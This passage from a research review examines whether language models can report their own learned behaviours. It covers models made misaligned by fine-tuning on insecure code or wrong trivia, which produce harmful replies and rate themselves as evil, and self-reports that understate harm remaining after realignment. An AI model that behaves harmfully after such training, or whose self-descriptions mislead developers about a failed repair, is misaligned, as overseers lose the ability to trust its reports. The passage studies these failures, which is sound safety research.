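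The models rated themselves on six pairs of opposites, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most misaligned, the average self-rating was 0.04 before the harmful training, 0.53 after it and 0.19 after realignment. The researchers also gave the models 320 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and GPT-4.1 scored how harmful the replies were. Across all 15 versions, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with self-rated harmfulness.

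The 0.53 should be interpreted cautiously, because a model that answered at random would score about 0.50. The researchers report that the models trained on insecure code often gave random or irrelevant output, and they scored ambiguous answers as 0.5 in two of the four question formats. The largest trivia model is better evidence, since its self-ratings ranged from 0.56 to 0.89 across the six pairs. But that model had learned to give wrong answers, and "evil" could simply be its wrong answer to a question about itself.

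A control that asked the misaligned models the same questions about AI assistants in general, or about some other model, would help here. If they called either evil too, the training would have changed how they answer such questions, not just how they describe themselves. Vaugrante and colleagues didn't run this control, and they acknowledge that the self-descriptions may be a learned behaviour.

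The self-ratings were also less reliable in the smaller models. After realignment on trivia, the two smaller models' self-ratings fell, but much of their harmful behaviour remained. The smallest coding model was slightly more harmful after realignment than before (0.23 compared with 0.21). A developer who relied on self-ratings could therefore conclude too early that a repair had worked.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they learned in fine-tuning, because models without this training report them unreliably. It leaves open whether the trained reports count as introspection in the strict sense.

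### Does the difference lie in the training, the task or the controls?

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four open models, each on records of its own behaviour, to test the effect of this training. One set of examples gave each model its rate of answering "Yes" to different families of questions. These examples were meant to teach the model how much its answers depend on whether "Yes" or "No" endorses a behaviour, which is a form of response bias.

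The models learned to predict the bias well on new families of questions. The correlations between their predictions and the measured bias were between −0.17 and 0.76 before training and between 0.71 and 0.95 afterwards.

But the training also changed the bias, so the records used for training became out of date. For Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed most, the trained model's predictions correlated 0.93 with its behaviour after training but only 0.74 with its behaviour before training. A tester therefore has to measure the behaviour again after training a model to describe it.

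The gains hardly spread to other behaviours. Self-reports of demographic bias improved in all four models, with correlations rising by 0.04 to 0.41, but in three of them part of the gain came from the model becoming more like the other models and so easier to predict. Self-reports of sycophancy and exam accuracy did not improve consistently.

Blandfort and Pawar then trained models on 30,000 examples, using a method similar to Binder and colleagues'. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the average correlation between the models' self-reports and their behaviour in the evaluations barely changed for Llama (0.18 to 0.19) and rose only slightly for Qwen (0.13 to 0.20).

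This result suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the difference in tasks. Binder and colleagues asked what a model would do with one prompt, which it can work out by processing that prompt. Blandfort and Pawar asked, as trait questionnaires do, how often it would do something across many prompts, most of which it couldn't see.

The studies also made different comparisons. Vaugrante and colleagues compared the overall self-ratings of models that training had made very different, while Blandfort and Pawar tested whether one model could rank the conditions under which it behaves worse. A model's self-ratings could reflect a large general change in its behavior even if the model could not identify the exam subjects in which it behaves worse.

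Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the gains were limited because a rate across many situations may not be represented anywhere in a single pass through the model. By contrast, a model's next reply is represented in the activations that produce it, so training only has to connect the answer to that information. Plunkett's results count against a strict version of this idea, because those models could report weights they had learned from many separate decisions. However, each weight may have been active whenever the model made a choice.

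With an open model, researchers could test this directly by training a linear probe to predict the model's own rates from its activations as it answers questions about itself. If the probe predicted those rates and the self-report did not, the model would have the information but not use it in its answer, as Ferrara found for steered states. A failed probe would be weaker evidence, because a linear probe can miss information that the model has.
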